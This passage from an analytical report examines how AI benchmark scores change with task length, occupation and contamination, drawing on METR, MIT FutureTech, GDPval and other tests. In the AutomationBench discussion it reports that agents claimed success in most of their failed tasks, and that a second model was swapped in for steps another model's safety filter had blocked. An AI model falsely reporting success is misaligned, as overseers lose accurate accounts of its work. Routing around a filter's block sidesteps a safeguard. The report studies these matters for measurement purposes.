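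Within each kind of work, AI's success rate could still fall more steeply with project length than the flat line suggests. If longer projects are more often of kinds that suit AI, such as coding, that could cancel out the effect of length. Errors in the freelancers' own records of their hours would flatten the line further. Even so, a single time horizon for all remote work would be misleading, because a project's length wouldn't predict whether a model could complete it.

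### METR's comparison across fields

METR's 2025 comparison used nine existing tests, from mathematics contests to robot control, along with data on self-driving cars. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, science questions, and mathematics and programming contests, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

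These results support exponential growth in AI time horizons in several fields, but not the idea that horizons are the same length across fields. In January 2026, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours on software tasks.

The comparison is also weaker evidence about length than it seems. To estimate a slope, METR needed separate scores for easy and hard tasks, or for individual ones. Where it had only a model's overall score, it assumed the slope of −0.6 from its own tasks. It did this for OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, so the short horizons it estimated there depend on the assumption that longer computer tasks are harder. METR listed checking this as future work. The OSWorld paper had reported inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it examined, and a model that can't click accurately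 will fail many short tasks too.

Where METR could estimate how success changes with task length, it sometimes found almost no change. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos of under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success would fall to 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. To check whether irrelevant footage in the long videos explained this, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from a test that records how much of each video is relevant. Success fell by only 0.9 percentage points per doubling of the relevant footage, and the true effect could be zero. METR's explanation is that answering a question about a longer video doesn't take more steps.

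SWE-Lancer, a test made of freelance programming jobs, provides the result closest to paid work. How often OpenAI's o1 model succeeded did not correlate significantly with a job's price, which should be a decent guide to the hours involved. METR found this surprising because the jobs resemble other software tests, and in January it still had no explanation. So even in software, whether longer tasks are harder may depend on how researchers choose and measure the tasks.

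METR's rule is not to use time horizons for a test if most models have a slope weaker than −0.25. When the slope is that weak, it considers the time a task takes humans too poor a predictor of whether the model will succeed.

### What happens in real use

Evidence from people's use of AI shows that its success rate falls as tasks get longer, though probably gently. Anthropic (2026) analyzed a million conversations in its Claude app and a million exchanges through its programming interface, which mostly serves businesses. The sample dates from November 2025, when most users had Sonnet 4.5. According to The Decoder, Claude succeeded on about 60% of the programming-interface tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours.

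Success fell to 50% at a task length of about 3.5 hours on the programming interface and 19 hours in the app. A small difference in performance can produce a gap this large. If the slope is −0.1, a difference of six percentage points in success is enough to move the 50% point from 3.5 hours to 19.

Anthropic points out that app users can break a long job into steps and correct Claude along the way, so these figures don't measure end-to-end completion. Users also bring tasks they expect to work. Someone who doubts that Claude can do a ten-hour job may never ask, which removes likely failures from the data and makes the decline in success on longer tasks look gentler. Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed.

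### A survey of 6,648 work tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, is the largest test of the assumption and avoids this selection by users. Workers rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The first version, in March 2026, had about 17,000 ratings, and the extended data has 60,845.

From O*NET's 18,786 tasks, GPT-4 selected 11,768 for which a text-based model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote short scenarios for these tasks, each with all the necessary information. The ratings so far cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 scenarios. Five models answered each scenario, from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025. Answers were limited to 700 words.

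The raters were U.S. workers on the survey platform Prolific, with at least six months of experience in the occupation. They confirmed that the scenario was realistic and estimated how long it would take a person. The median was 2.75 hours. In a five-minute scenario, a restaurant's payment system has failed and the worker must write three itemized checks by hand. One model charged two groups $6 each for half a plate of calamari, although the whole plate cost $6 after the discount. In a one-week scenario, the worker must design a nine-month program to develop future leaders at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

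The raters, who were not told that AI had written the answers, scored them on a nine-point scale by how a hypothetical manager would see them. Scores of 1 to 3 mean the work needs redoing, 4 to 6 mean it is useful after edits, and 7 to 9 mean it needs no edits.

| Score required | Quality without edits | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or higher | At least minimally sufficient | 60% |
| 8 or higher | At least average | 49.7% |
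| 9 | Superior | 27% |

At the lowest of these bars, the log-odds of acceptance fell by 0.27 when a task took ten times as long. This is a slope of only about −0.08 per doubling, since a tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings. The next table shows what different slopes mean for a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length.

| Tasks | Slope per doubling | Success on tasks ten times as long |
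|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | −0.6 | 17% |
| METR's minimum for using time horizons | −0.25 | 40% |
| MIT FutureTech's survey | −0.08 | 53% |
| Remote Labor Index | Zero or slightly positive | 60% or slightly more |

Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern a "crashing wave", in which AI quickly goes from failing most tasks of a certain length to completing most of them. In a "rising tide", AI's success rate improves gradually on short and long tasks alike. Their results clearly fit the "rising tide" better.

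### Why the slope is so flat

Mertens and colleagues checked several ways the flat slope could be an error. METR's data includes tasks that take seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones made METR's slope only slightly flatter. Random errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the slope, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculate for METR's data.

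They think the kind of task is a more important reason. METR's tasks are relatively deterministic, such as finding a particular bug, whereas much office work has many acceptable answers. They also model a task as a chain of steps in which one fatal error ruins the result. In this model, success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer if the longer tasks have much longer chains. In the market report, for example, profiling 20 competitors instead of ten takes longer, but a mistake in one profile doesn't spoil the next, whereas one mistake in a forecast built on 20 linked calculations can spoil the whole forecast.

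The 700-word limit could be another reason. A model can't deliver a week's work in 700 words, so for the longest scenarios the raters may have compared an outline with the time needed for the full job. One scenario asks for a training session with a quick-reference guide and a quiz. The answer that Mertens and colleagues present as good tells the trainer to send out links to a guide and a quiz, but contains neither. If raters accept a plan instead of the finished product, long tasks will look easier than they are.

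### Differences between job families

The March version reports separate results for 22 job families, O*NET's term for its broad groups of occupations. The table shows eight of them, with each slope converted to a slope per doubling of human time so it can be compared with METR's.

| Job family | Slope per doubling | 95% interval | Accepted at 7 or higher | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | −0.28 | −0.44 to −0.12 | 68.9% | 485 |
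| Architecture and engineering | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.03 | 52.8% | 580 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | −0.12 | −0.19 to −0.05 | 55.2% | 1,035 |
| Management | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 52.7% | 1,920 |
| Computer and mathematical | −0.08 | −0.13 to −0.02 | 55.9% | 1,955 |
| Business and financial operations | −0.06 | −0.13 to +0.01 | 56.7% | 1,475 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.05 | −0.11 to +0.01 | 63.2% | 1,865 |
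| Legal | −0.01 | −0.20 to +0.18 | 46.8% | 250 |

Success fell significantly with length in only six of the 22 families. Length may still matter in the other 16, because many of them had few ratings. The legal slope, for example, is based on only 250 ratings and could be clearly negative or clearly positive. Only personal care's slope is steep enough to meet METR's minimum.

The computer and mathematical family gives the best comparison with METR because it covers the same field. Its slope is about −0.08 per doubling, roughly an eighth of METR's −0.6, so MIT FutureTech's inclusion of other occupations can't fully explain the difference between the two studies. The tasks and grading probably matter more. METR's agents must produce work that passes an automated check, while the survey's models write a short text for a person to judge.

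Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest acceptance rate, at 72.5%, and legal work had the lowest. But the survey tested only the part of a mechanic's work that a model can do in writing, so this doesn't mean that AI is closer to replacing mechanics than lawyers.

### Newer models and larger models

Mertens and colleagues also separated the gains from newer models and from larger ones. Models released in 2025 did better than older ones by about 0.36 log-odds on both short and long tasks, equivalent to about nine percentage points when success is near 60%. The advantage of models with more than 100 billion parameters shrank with task length, from about 0.44 log-odds on ten-minute tasks to 0.26 on tasks of about 17 hours.

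One possible reason is that long tasks require a model to combine many short steps, which may take extra training as well as a larger model. The comparison by release date matters more for predicting future progress. It suggests that new generations of models raise the whole curve without changing its slope, as the study's projection assumes.

### How a flat slope produces a short doubling time

For the leading models in the survey, success falls by 0.308 log-odds per tenfold increase in task length and rises by 0.411 per year of release date. Making a task twice as long costs 0.308 × log₁₀2, or 0.093 log-odds. The doubling time is therefore

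0.093/0.411 = 0.226 years

or about 2.7 months. This is faster than METR's estimates for software, but it mostly reflects the flat slope. A yearly gain of 0.411 log-odds raises success from 60% to 69%. Because success hardly depends on length, that modest gain is enough to make tasks 22 times as long equally likely to succeed.

With METR's slope of −0.6, the same yearly gain would give a doubling time of about 17 months. METR's trend is much faster than that because the models' log-odds on its tasks improve about four times as fast. The table compares the two trends, using METR's revised growth rate for models since 2023.

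| | METR's tasks | MIT FutureTech's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds lost per doubling of task length | 0.6 | 0.093 |
| Log-odds gained per year | 1.67 | 0.41 |
| Doubling time | 4.3 months | 2.7 months |
| Time to go from 10% to 90% success at a fixed task length | 2.6 years | 10.7 years |

The survey has the shorter doubling time, but AI takes four times as long to go from mostly failing at its tasks to mostly succeeding. A forecaster who compared only the doubling times would wrongly expect that change to be faster in the survey. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. They note that a nearly flat line could have an extremely short doubling time even if automation hardly increased.

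A flat slope also makes the horizon very sensitive to the acceptance bar. In the March version, the leading models of mid-2024 had a 50% horizon of about three hours for minimally sufficient work but nine minutes for average work. Raising the bar by one point made the horizon 20 times shorter. The doubling time was also unstable; it was 3.8 months in March, which implies ninefold growth in a year instead of 22-fold. The failure rate's halving time changed much less, from 2.4–3.2 years to 2.2–2.8.

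### The projection for 2030

Murray's article for MIT's business school, *How will AI automation hit*, gives the study's latest projection that by 2030 models will do minimally sufficient work on most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time. The halving times roughly reproduce this range. The equation for leading models puts failure rates in the third quarter of 2025 at about 21% on five-minute tasks and 37% on 24-hour tasks. By mid-2030, about 4.9 years later, the first rate would fall to 5% if it halves every 2.2 years, and the second would fall to 11% if it halves every 2.8 years. Success rates would then be between 89% and 95%.

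The published range reaches a little higher partly because the halving time gets shorter as models improve. When the success rate is p, the equation implies a halving time of about

0.693/(0.411p)

years. That is 2.8 years at 60% success and 2.2 at 75%, and it approaches 1.7 as success nears 100%.

Even so, the equation predicts that the success rate on a task of the median length, 2.75 hours, will reach 90% around the end of 2028 but 99% only in late 2034. This delay matters for work in which rare errors have serious consequences. According to METR's January note, some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

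The projection covers less work than "most text-based tasks" might suggest. GPT-4 excluded 37% of O*NET's tasks at the start, and raters have not yet covered two-fifths of the rest. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that occupations whose workers are hard to survey may be harder to automate. The models also received all the information they needed, which in a real office may be scattered, confidential or expensive to collect.

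The standard of acceptance is probably the biggest weakness. The raters had to imagine a manager's reaction, and nobody had to use the answers. Their 60% acceptance rate is an average over 41 models, some small and old, yet the best agent on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Much of that gap comes from the index's visual and audio work. But Epoch AI's staff, who judged mostly written and analytical work that they would have had to use, rejected or wanted to revise every deliverable from much stronger models. If real managers are stricter than the imagined ones, AI will reach the 88% to 97% later than projected.

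The projection also extends about 15 months of progress by almost five years, since the leading models in the analysis date from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Success rates in that period mostly stayed between 40% and 70%, and the forecast depends on a part of the curve with almost no data. Mertens and colleagues got similar results with a different type of curve, but it also assumes that progress continues at the same pace.

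They call the projection an upper bound because they expect that pace to slow. The computing power used to train leading models has already grown by several orders of magnitude, and further growth may become too expensive. Algorithms may be improving more slowly, and computer chips are approaching physical limits. But the equation doesn't rule out faster progress, and METR's horizons showed no slowdown in 2026. The survey's raters could test the projection well before 2030 by scoring current models. On a 2.75-hour task, the equation predicts that success will rise from about 70% for the leading models of August 2025 to 80% for those of December 2026.

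## Why trends differ across occupations and kinds of task

GDPval's win rate and MIT FutureTech's projection are averages over many occupations, so they can rise steadily even if AI improves quickly in some occupations and hardly at all in others. Current scores also differ widely between fields. Nearly every model scored zero in law and finance on one demanding test from November 2026, while the best models solve about 80% of the research-level mathematics problems on another test. Several explanations each account for only part of this pattern.

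### GDPval by sector, occupation and file type

In GDPval's first results, from 2025, the strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail trade and wholesale trade, but every model did badly in some other sectors. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance varied in the same way between occupations. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, models did especially well on software developers' and editors' tasks, where the prompt could hold all the necessary context.

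The ranking of occupations is unreliable because the public set has only five tasks per occupation. With nine comparisons per task, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is between 7 and 22 points, depending on how much comparisons of the same task agree. Task length also affects the ranking, because win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. An occupation with many quick tasks will therefore look easier for AI.

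The gaps between file types were large. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives these win rates:

| Deliverable | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel spreadsheet | 45% | 36% |
| PDF | 46% | – |
| PowerPoint slides | 48% | – |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

The Decoder suspects that neat layout and good visuals raise the scores of PDFs and slide decks even when the content is no better, an advantage that plain text doesn't offer. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so they may be harder. But that can't explain why the two models' ranking reverses between formats. Both models did the same tasks, yet Claude was 8 points behind GPT-5 in plain text and 9 points ahead in spreadsheets. This fits the graders' view that Claude's work looked better and GPT-5's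 was more accurate.

Plain text hardly affects the overall score because PDFs, spreadsheets and the "other" category make up more than 80% of deliverables. Claude's overall rate of 47.6% overstates its success with plain text by a factor of about three.

### Whether later models closed the gaps

GDPval's published results don't show how trends differ across occupations. At a 2026 conference, Patwardhan and colleagues reported an overall rate of about 74% for the top model but gave no new rates by occupation. OpenAI's later announcements also give only overall rates.

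GPT-5.5's overall rate of 84.9% is compatible with very low rates in some occupations. If each of the 44 occupations has equal weight, seven of them could be at 14% if the others averaged about 98%. If only one were at 14%, the other 43 would average 86.5%, so that one occupation would lower the overall rate by less than two percentage points.

Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, tests models separately in several fields and has scored successive versions of some of them. The table gives results from its *Benchmarks*.

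| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | 83.2% | 79.2% | – | 76.8% | 83.2% |
| Questions about PDFs | 30.7% | 35.0% | – | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| Spreadsheets | – | 22.0% | 16.9% | 29.1% | 38.3% |
| Finance | 11.8% | 33.5% | 4.5% | 40.5% | 42.5% |
| Healthcare | 4.4% | 25.2% | 2.8% | 34.0% | 48.3% |
| Tax | – | 4.0% | – | 10.8% | 10.8% |

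Some gaps between categories of work narrowed from one model to the next, and one reversed. GPT-5.6 Sol did 26 points better on PDFs than in healthcare, but the gap was 10 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5 did 12 points better on spreadsheets than in finance, while its successor did 11 points worse on spreadsheets than in finance.

Whether the gap between two fields grows or shrinks can also depend on the scale. Between the two OpenAI models, the gap between finance and healthcare grew slightly, from 7.4 percentage points to 8.3. Measured in the threshold model's spreads, it shrank from about 0.5 to 0.2, because a gain from 4% to 25% represents a larger improvement in quality than a gain from 12% to 34%.

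The finance and healthcare tests have agents carry out long assignments, while the PDF and spreadsheet tests have models draw conclusions from files, so the difference in trends may have more to do with the kind of task than with the industry. The tax test is an exception, because its assignments are also long but scores remain very low. Its 50 assignments come with 1,789 files, and an attempt passes only if it reaches 95% on the rubric.

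Surge AI benefits from finding tasks that models fail, because a developer whose model does badly has a reason to buy more data. This is a stronger reason to doubt how low these scores are than to doubt the differences between successive models on the same test.

Some qualities of the same work can also improve while others get worse. On its test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's analysis was better than GPT-5.6 Sol's but its presentation was worse. A client who cares mostly about correct figures would therefore see a different trend from one who cares mostly about attractive slides.

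### Mathematics and software

Epoch AI calculates separate versions of its Capabilities Index for mathematics and software engineering. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

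The top overall score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the software index rises at a similar pace, Astra was two to three months behind Fable 5.1 in that field. The six-point difference between Astra's mathematics and software scores is harder to interpret because the two indices use different tests. Epoch AI also acknowledges that a specialized model can score low on the overall index even if it is very capable in its own field.

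Epoch AI doesn't sell models or training data, but OpenAI funded Epoch's FrontierMath test, so even Epoch has had a financial tie to a company it evaluates.

### Business functions on AutomationBench

Zapier, which sells software that connects business applications, bases its AutomationBench test on its customers' workflows. An agent gets one request in a simulated company and has to update records, send emails or make other changes. A program then checks the state of the company's data, and a single wrong result fails the task. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives the best score in each function:

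| Business function | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 68.0% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Operations | 68.0% | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Finance | 65.0% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Sales | 59.0% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Support | 46.0% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Human resources | 43.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra |

The test has more than 600 tasks across six functions, or roughly 100 in each, so the 25-point gap between marketing and human resources is too large to be due to chance. Zapier promotes the test alongside its own service for running AI agents, so it gains if readers conclude that agents are useful, but the scores are too low to do much to advertise them.

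### GDPx and its zeros

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, expects most early AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models are worth their high price. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) therefore left government, real estate and insurance out of *GDPx* and chose 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and software engineering. They wanted tasks that leading models would usually fail, and the best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%.

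No model led in every field. Opus 5.5 was best at chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading; Gemini 4 Carbon at biology and software engineering; and GPT-6 Astra at materials science and research on AI self-improvement. In finance and law, almost every model scored zero.

Those zero scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because GDPx has only 206 tasks, or about 19 per field. A model that could do 15% of such tasks would still fail all 19 about one time in 20. The grading in finance and law also gives no credit for work that falls just short.

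Later in November, GPT-6.2 Astra raised the top score to 19.3%, although it was weak at software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) also ranks models with partial credit to get more information from finance and law. The average rose seven points in less than a month, but a bank or law firm could learn little from this about its own work.

SemiAnalysis made the tasks with 14 specialized data companies. Like Surge AI, such companies can profit from showing developers where their models fail.

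Some differences between fields come from refusals rather than a lack of ability. Safety filters stop certain models from attempting some GDPx tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Partly for that reason, Kan and colleagues consider Meta's Muse Wonder Full the best available model for cybersecurity. Filters can also interfere with office work. On AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 took over from Fable 5.1 on about 40% of tasks because Fable's filter had blocked a step. A developer can loosen a filter at any time, and scores in the affected field would then jump without any improvement in the model.

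A task's field is a poor guide to how well AI does it. The best score on finance tasks is 65% on AutomationBench, 42.5% on Surge AI's test and about zero on GDPx. The finance tasks in these tests range from updating a payment record to solving problems chosen to defeat the best models.

### Possible causes

Models are easier to train on tasks that can be checked automatically, which may explain why they improve faster at some kinds of work than others. Results in mathematics fit this explanation well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whereas models did poorly on METR's tasks that need judgment. But a program checks every task on AutomationBench, and the best scores still range from 43% to 68%. Ease of checking can't explain that difference, unless human resources work is harder for developers to check during training than it was for Zapier in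 its test.

**Models may do better at work with more training data.** Programmers have published vast amounts of code, and models did well on software developers' tasks in GDPval. Tax files are mostly confidential, which may help explain models' low scores on Surge AI's tax test. The results for plain text don't fit this pattern well. Models have more plain text to learn from than anything else, yet Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both did worst on plain-text deliverables.

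Models can also succeed without published examples. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, without knowing of any public instructions for doing so. The model worked out how to control the keys from the code of two apps and wrote six games. Developers don't disclose how much data they have for each field, so outsiders can't properly test whether differences in data explain the differences in trends. Developers can also create or buy data, so a shortage may not last once they deliberately train models on a kind of professional work.

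**The need for visual or software skills** explains much of why scores are low on the Remote Labor Index, where most projects involve images or sound. It is also consistent with some early GDPval failures. Glaring formatting errors affected 86% of GPT-5's PowerPoint files, and a prompt telling the model to inspect its work as images reduced this to 64%. With the prompt, the share of runs in which the model looked at its deliverables rose from 15% to 97%, so the errors were partly due to its not checking the files.

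Surge AI's results don't fit, since the best model scores 71.6% at reading specialized charts but only 38.3% on spreadsheets. On AutomationBench, agents control applications through text commands instead of clicking on a screen, yet they fail most human resources tasks. Agents are also getting better at using software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long per task.

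**Tasks differ in how much context their instructions leave out.** One AutomationBench task asks the agent to mark a deal as won and tell the right team. The agent has to deal with three customers with similar names, an outdated exchange rate next to the current one, and a policy on whom to notify that exists only in an email. It can do the other steps competently and still fail because it never looked for the policy. In one analysis by Zapier, agents reported success in 72% to 91% of failures, depending on the model.

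Having to work out what needs doing doesn't always make a task harder for AI agents. Surge AI's healthcare tasks require it, yet the best model passes 48.3%, ten percentage points more than on spreadsheet tasks, where the evidence is in the file. Fable 5.2 also coped with vague instructions when Mollick asked it to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas and produced a plan that would have impressed Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, if it had come from a team of MBA students. Mollick stopped the experiment before it could show whether the model could run the business.

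Fable 5.2 had more trouble with taste. When Mollick asked it for an engaging website based on a famously hard poetry course, the first version was accurate but dull. The model fixed this within minutes, but only after being told. Taste is hard to check and hard to specify in instructions, so this failure fits two of the explanations equally well.

The causes are also hard to separate in software, where success is easy to check, examples are plentiful and a prompt can often include the necessary context. Comparing scores from different tests can't separate them, since the tests also differ in difficulty and pass marks. A better method is to change one thing and keep the tasks the same. Patwardhan and colleagues did this by shortening GDPval's prompts to remove context, and GPT-5 did worse. That makes missing context the best supported of the four explanations, though the experiment doesn't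 show how much of the difference between occupations is due to missing context.

### Two occupations and one average

In a hypothetical example, a test covers two equally large occupations, editors and tax advisers, and in 2026 AI can do 10% of the tasks in each. AI then improves quickly at editing but not at all at tax advice.

| Year | Editors | Tax advisers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
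| 2027 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 2028 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 2029 | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| 2030 | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The average rises by exactly ten points a year, but only until AI can do all of the editors' tasks. It then stays at 55% until AI gets better at tax advice. A forecaster who defines automation as 90% of tasks and extends the earlier trend would predict 2034, which is four years too late for the editors, and there is no evidence that it is right for the tax advisers.

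The average also depends on how much weight each occupation gets. If there were three tax advisers for every editor, an average weighted by employment would reach 30% in 2030 instead of 50%. GDPval gives each occupation the same number of tasks, however many people work in it, so its average does not estimate the share of workers whose tasks AI can do.

A forecaster could predict the share of occupations in which AI passes 90%, rather than a single misleading date. In the example, that share is zero until 2029 and 50% in 2030. Estimating it would require measuring a separate trend for each occupation, and GDPval's public set has too few tasks per occupation to do that.

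## Training on the test and its effect on trends

Developers can train their models on the kinds of work that tests measure, so scores may rise faster than AI's ability to do the rest of an occupation. Leaked answers have inflated scores on a well-known coding test, but the few checks on agent tasks have found little sign of this. There is much stronger evidence that developers pay for training material from professionals. Training on this material can produce real gains, though perhaps only on similar work.

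### Four reasons a score can rise

Suppose the Danish company's market report becomes a test task, and a new model does much better on it than the previous one. The analyst's finished report may have been in the new model's training data, or the model may have found it on the web during the test. The developer may have trained the model on hundreds of close imitations of the task, such as a report on the French market for bicycle helmets with a five-year forecast. Or the developer may have trained it on many kinds of professional work, from budgets to contracts.

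Leaked answers and answers found online distort the measurement because they raise a model's score without helping it write a new report for a client. Training on close imitations of the test does make the model better at writing such reports, which is useful to people who need them, but the higher score isn't evidence of progress in market analysis generally. Broad training brings real gains on a wider range of work. It differs from close imitation only in degree, and outsiders rarely know what a developer used.

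Contamination steepens a trend only if it raises newer models' scores more than older models' scores. If it added ten points to every model's score, the slope would stay the same. But it probably does raise newer models' scores more, because public tasks have been online for longer by the time developers collect those models' training data. An AI judge that overrates newer models can also steepen a trend, even if no answers have leaked.

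### Leaked answers on coding tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real repair tasks from open-source software. A model completes a task if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks to test what they remembered. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only the task's ID.

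This knowledge also helped models pass. Some hidden checks require details that are missing from the instructions, such as a specific parameter name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them shows that it knew about the required parameter from the software's release notes. The best score on the test had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so even a small amount of contamination could explain much of the increase.

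OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. However, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%, so at least ten points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have checks that accept incomplete work. Others have unstated requirements that a model may have either guessed or remembered, and we can't tell which from the pass rate.

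OpenAI presents GDPval as a better approach because experts wrote its tasks privately. But some of those tasks are now public, and developers can train on them, intentionally or not. APEX-Agents is more exposed because all its tasks are public. The Remote Labor Index is less exposed because nearly all its projects are private. Leaks may matter less on these tests than on SWE-bench Verified, since a whole slide deck is probably harder for a model to reproduce from memory than a four-line code change.

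### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access can find test answers that were never in its training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on six sets of medical questions. On one older set, the main agent in the study found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. On most of the sets, it correctly answered more than 95% of the questions whose answers had leaked. But the leaks raised overall scores by no more than 4%, probably in part because the agent would have answered many of those questions correctly anyway.

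Finished professional work can also be online, including some of the freelancers' deliverables for the Remote Labor Index. The index's developers keep a blocklist of pages that host this work. Brand and Burnham point out that archives and other sites may have copies, but they expect the overall effect to be small. APEX-Agents avoids the problem by giving agents no web access.

About 5% of GDPval's public tasks (11 of them) assume a date that has since passed, so newer models with web access can look up what happened afterward. This can't explain much of the trend. If a model went from losing every comparison on those tasks to winning every one, its overall rate would rise by five points, but OpenAI's models gained 46 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Brand and Burnham also found two tasks with broken web links, which could make those tasks harder for newer models.

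### What developers buy from professionals

*OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, October 2025) described a secretive OpenAI project called Mercury, which paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models in Excel for deals such as stock market listings. Each contractor was expected to submit one model a week and follow the industry's formatting conventions, including italicized percentages. Reviewers sent back corrections before the work went into OpenAI's systems. At that pace, 100 contractors would produce about 5,000 examples in a year, ten times the number of tasks in APEX-Agents.

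OpenAI has also collected work that people did for other employers. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report, describes a project with the data company Handshake AI. Contractors uploaded documents, spreadsheets and other files from current or past jobs. Each submission included the original request and the deliverable, as GDPval's tasks do. The stated purpose was to test models, but OpenAI could also use the files to train them. The company told Bloomberg that it works with experts "to improve and evaluate" its models.

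By October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The rate was $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Mercor, which publishes APEX-Agents, is one of the platforms that place such experts with AI developers. A company that recruits lawyers both to write tests and to train models could easily produce training material that closely imitates its tests without meaning to, though this doesn't show that any of Mercor's test tasks influenced the training material.

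Other sellers offer whole archives. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes a WIRED report that data brokers were offering companies $350,000 to $1.8 million for internal documents, emails and Slack messages. The brokers claimed in their pitches that AI developers spend more than $45 billion on private data, but they have a reason to exaggerate. The price of one sale is better documented. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* that Google bought employee records, Microsoft Teams messages and millions of emails from the bankrupt Spirit Airlines for $10 million. A bill in Washington state would ban such sales even when the data is anonymous, so laws may limit the supply.

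Messages show how people request, discuss and correct work, which a finished spreadsheet doesn't. They could therefore help with the missing context that makes many office tasks hard for AI.

Cost alone probably won't limit this training to a few professions. If a financial model takes a banker ten hours, which is only a guess, paying 100 bankers on Mercury's terms would cost about $7.5 million a year. Paying 100 people in each of O*NET's 923 occupations on the same terms would cost about $7 billion a year.

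### How to separate the explanations

Researchers can retest models on tasks that rule out some of the explanations. The table shows what should happen to an apparent gain on each kind of task.

| Cause of the gain | Private tasks of the same kind | Tasks written after training | Reworded public tasks | New private test of the same skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Disappears | Disappears | Mostly disappears | Disappears |
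| Answers found online | Disappears | Remains if the answers are online | May remain | Disappears |
| Close imitations | Remains | Remains | Remains | Shrinks |
| Broad training | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Equal scores on public and private tasks are good evidence against leaks, but they don't show that a gain extends to other kinds of work. The right comparison for a trend is between gains rather than scores, because one set of tasks may be easier than the other. If a new model gains 40 points on public tasks and 25 on private ones, leaks could explain about 15 points of the public gain.

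*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) compared public and private versions of 41 kinds of electrical engineering task, such as choosing the settings for a protective relay. A program creates the private versions by changing the numbers in the public ones, so memorized answers don't help. Three agents each got broadly similar scores on both versions, but the best were already near the maximum, so a small inflation would be hard to detect. *GIM* (2026) made a similar comparison on general reasoning tasks with 47 model configurations. The public and private results correlated at about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public tasks.

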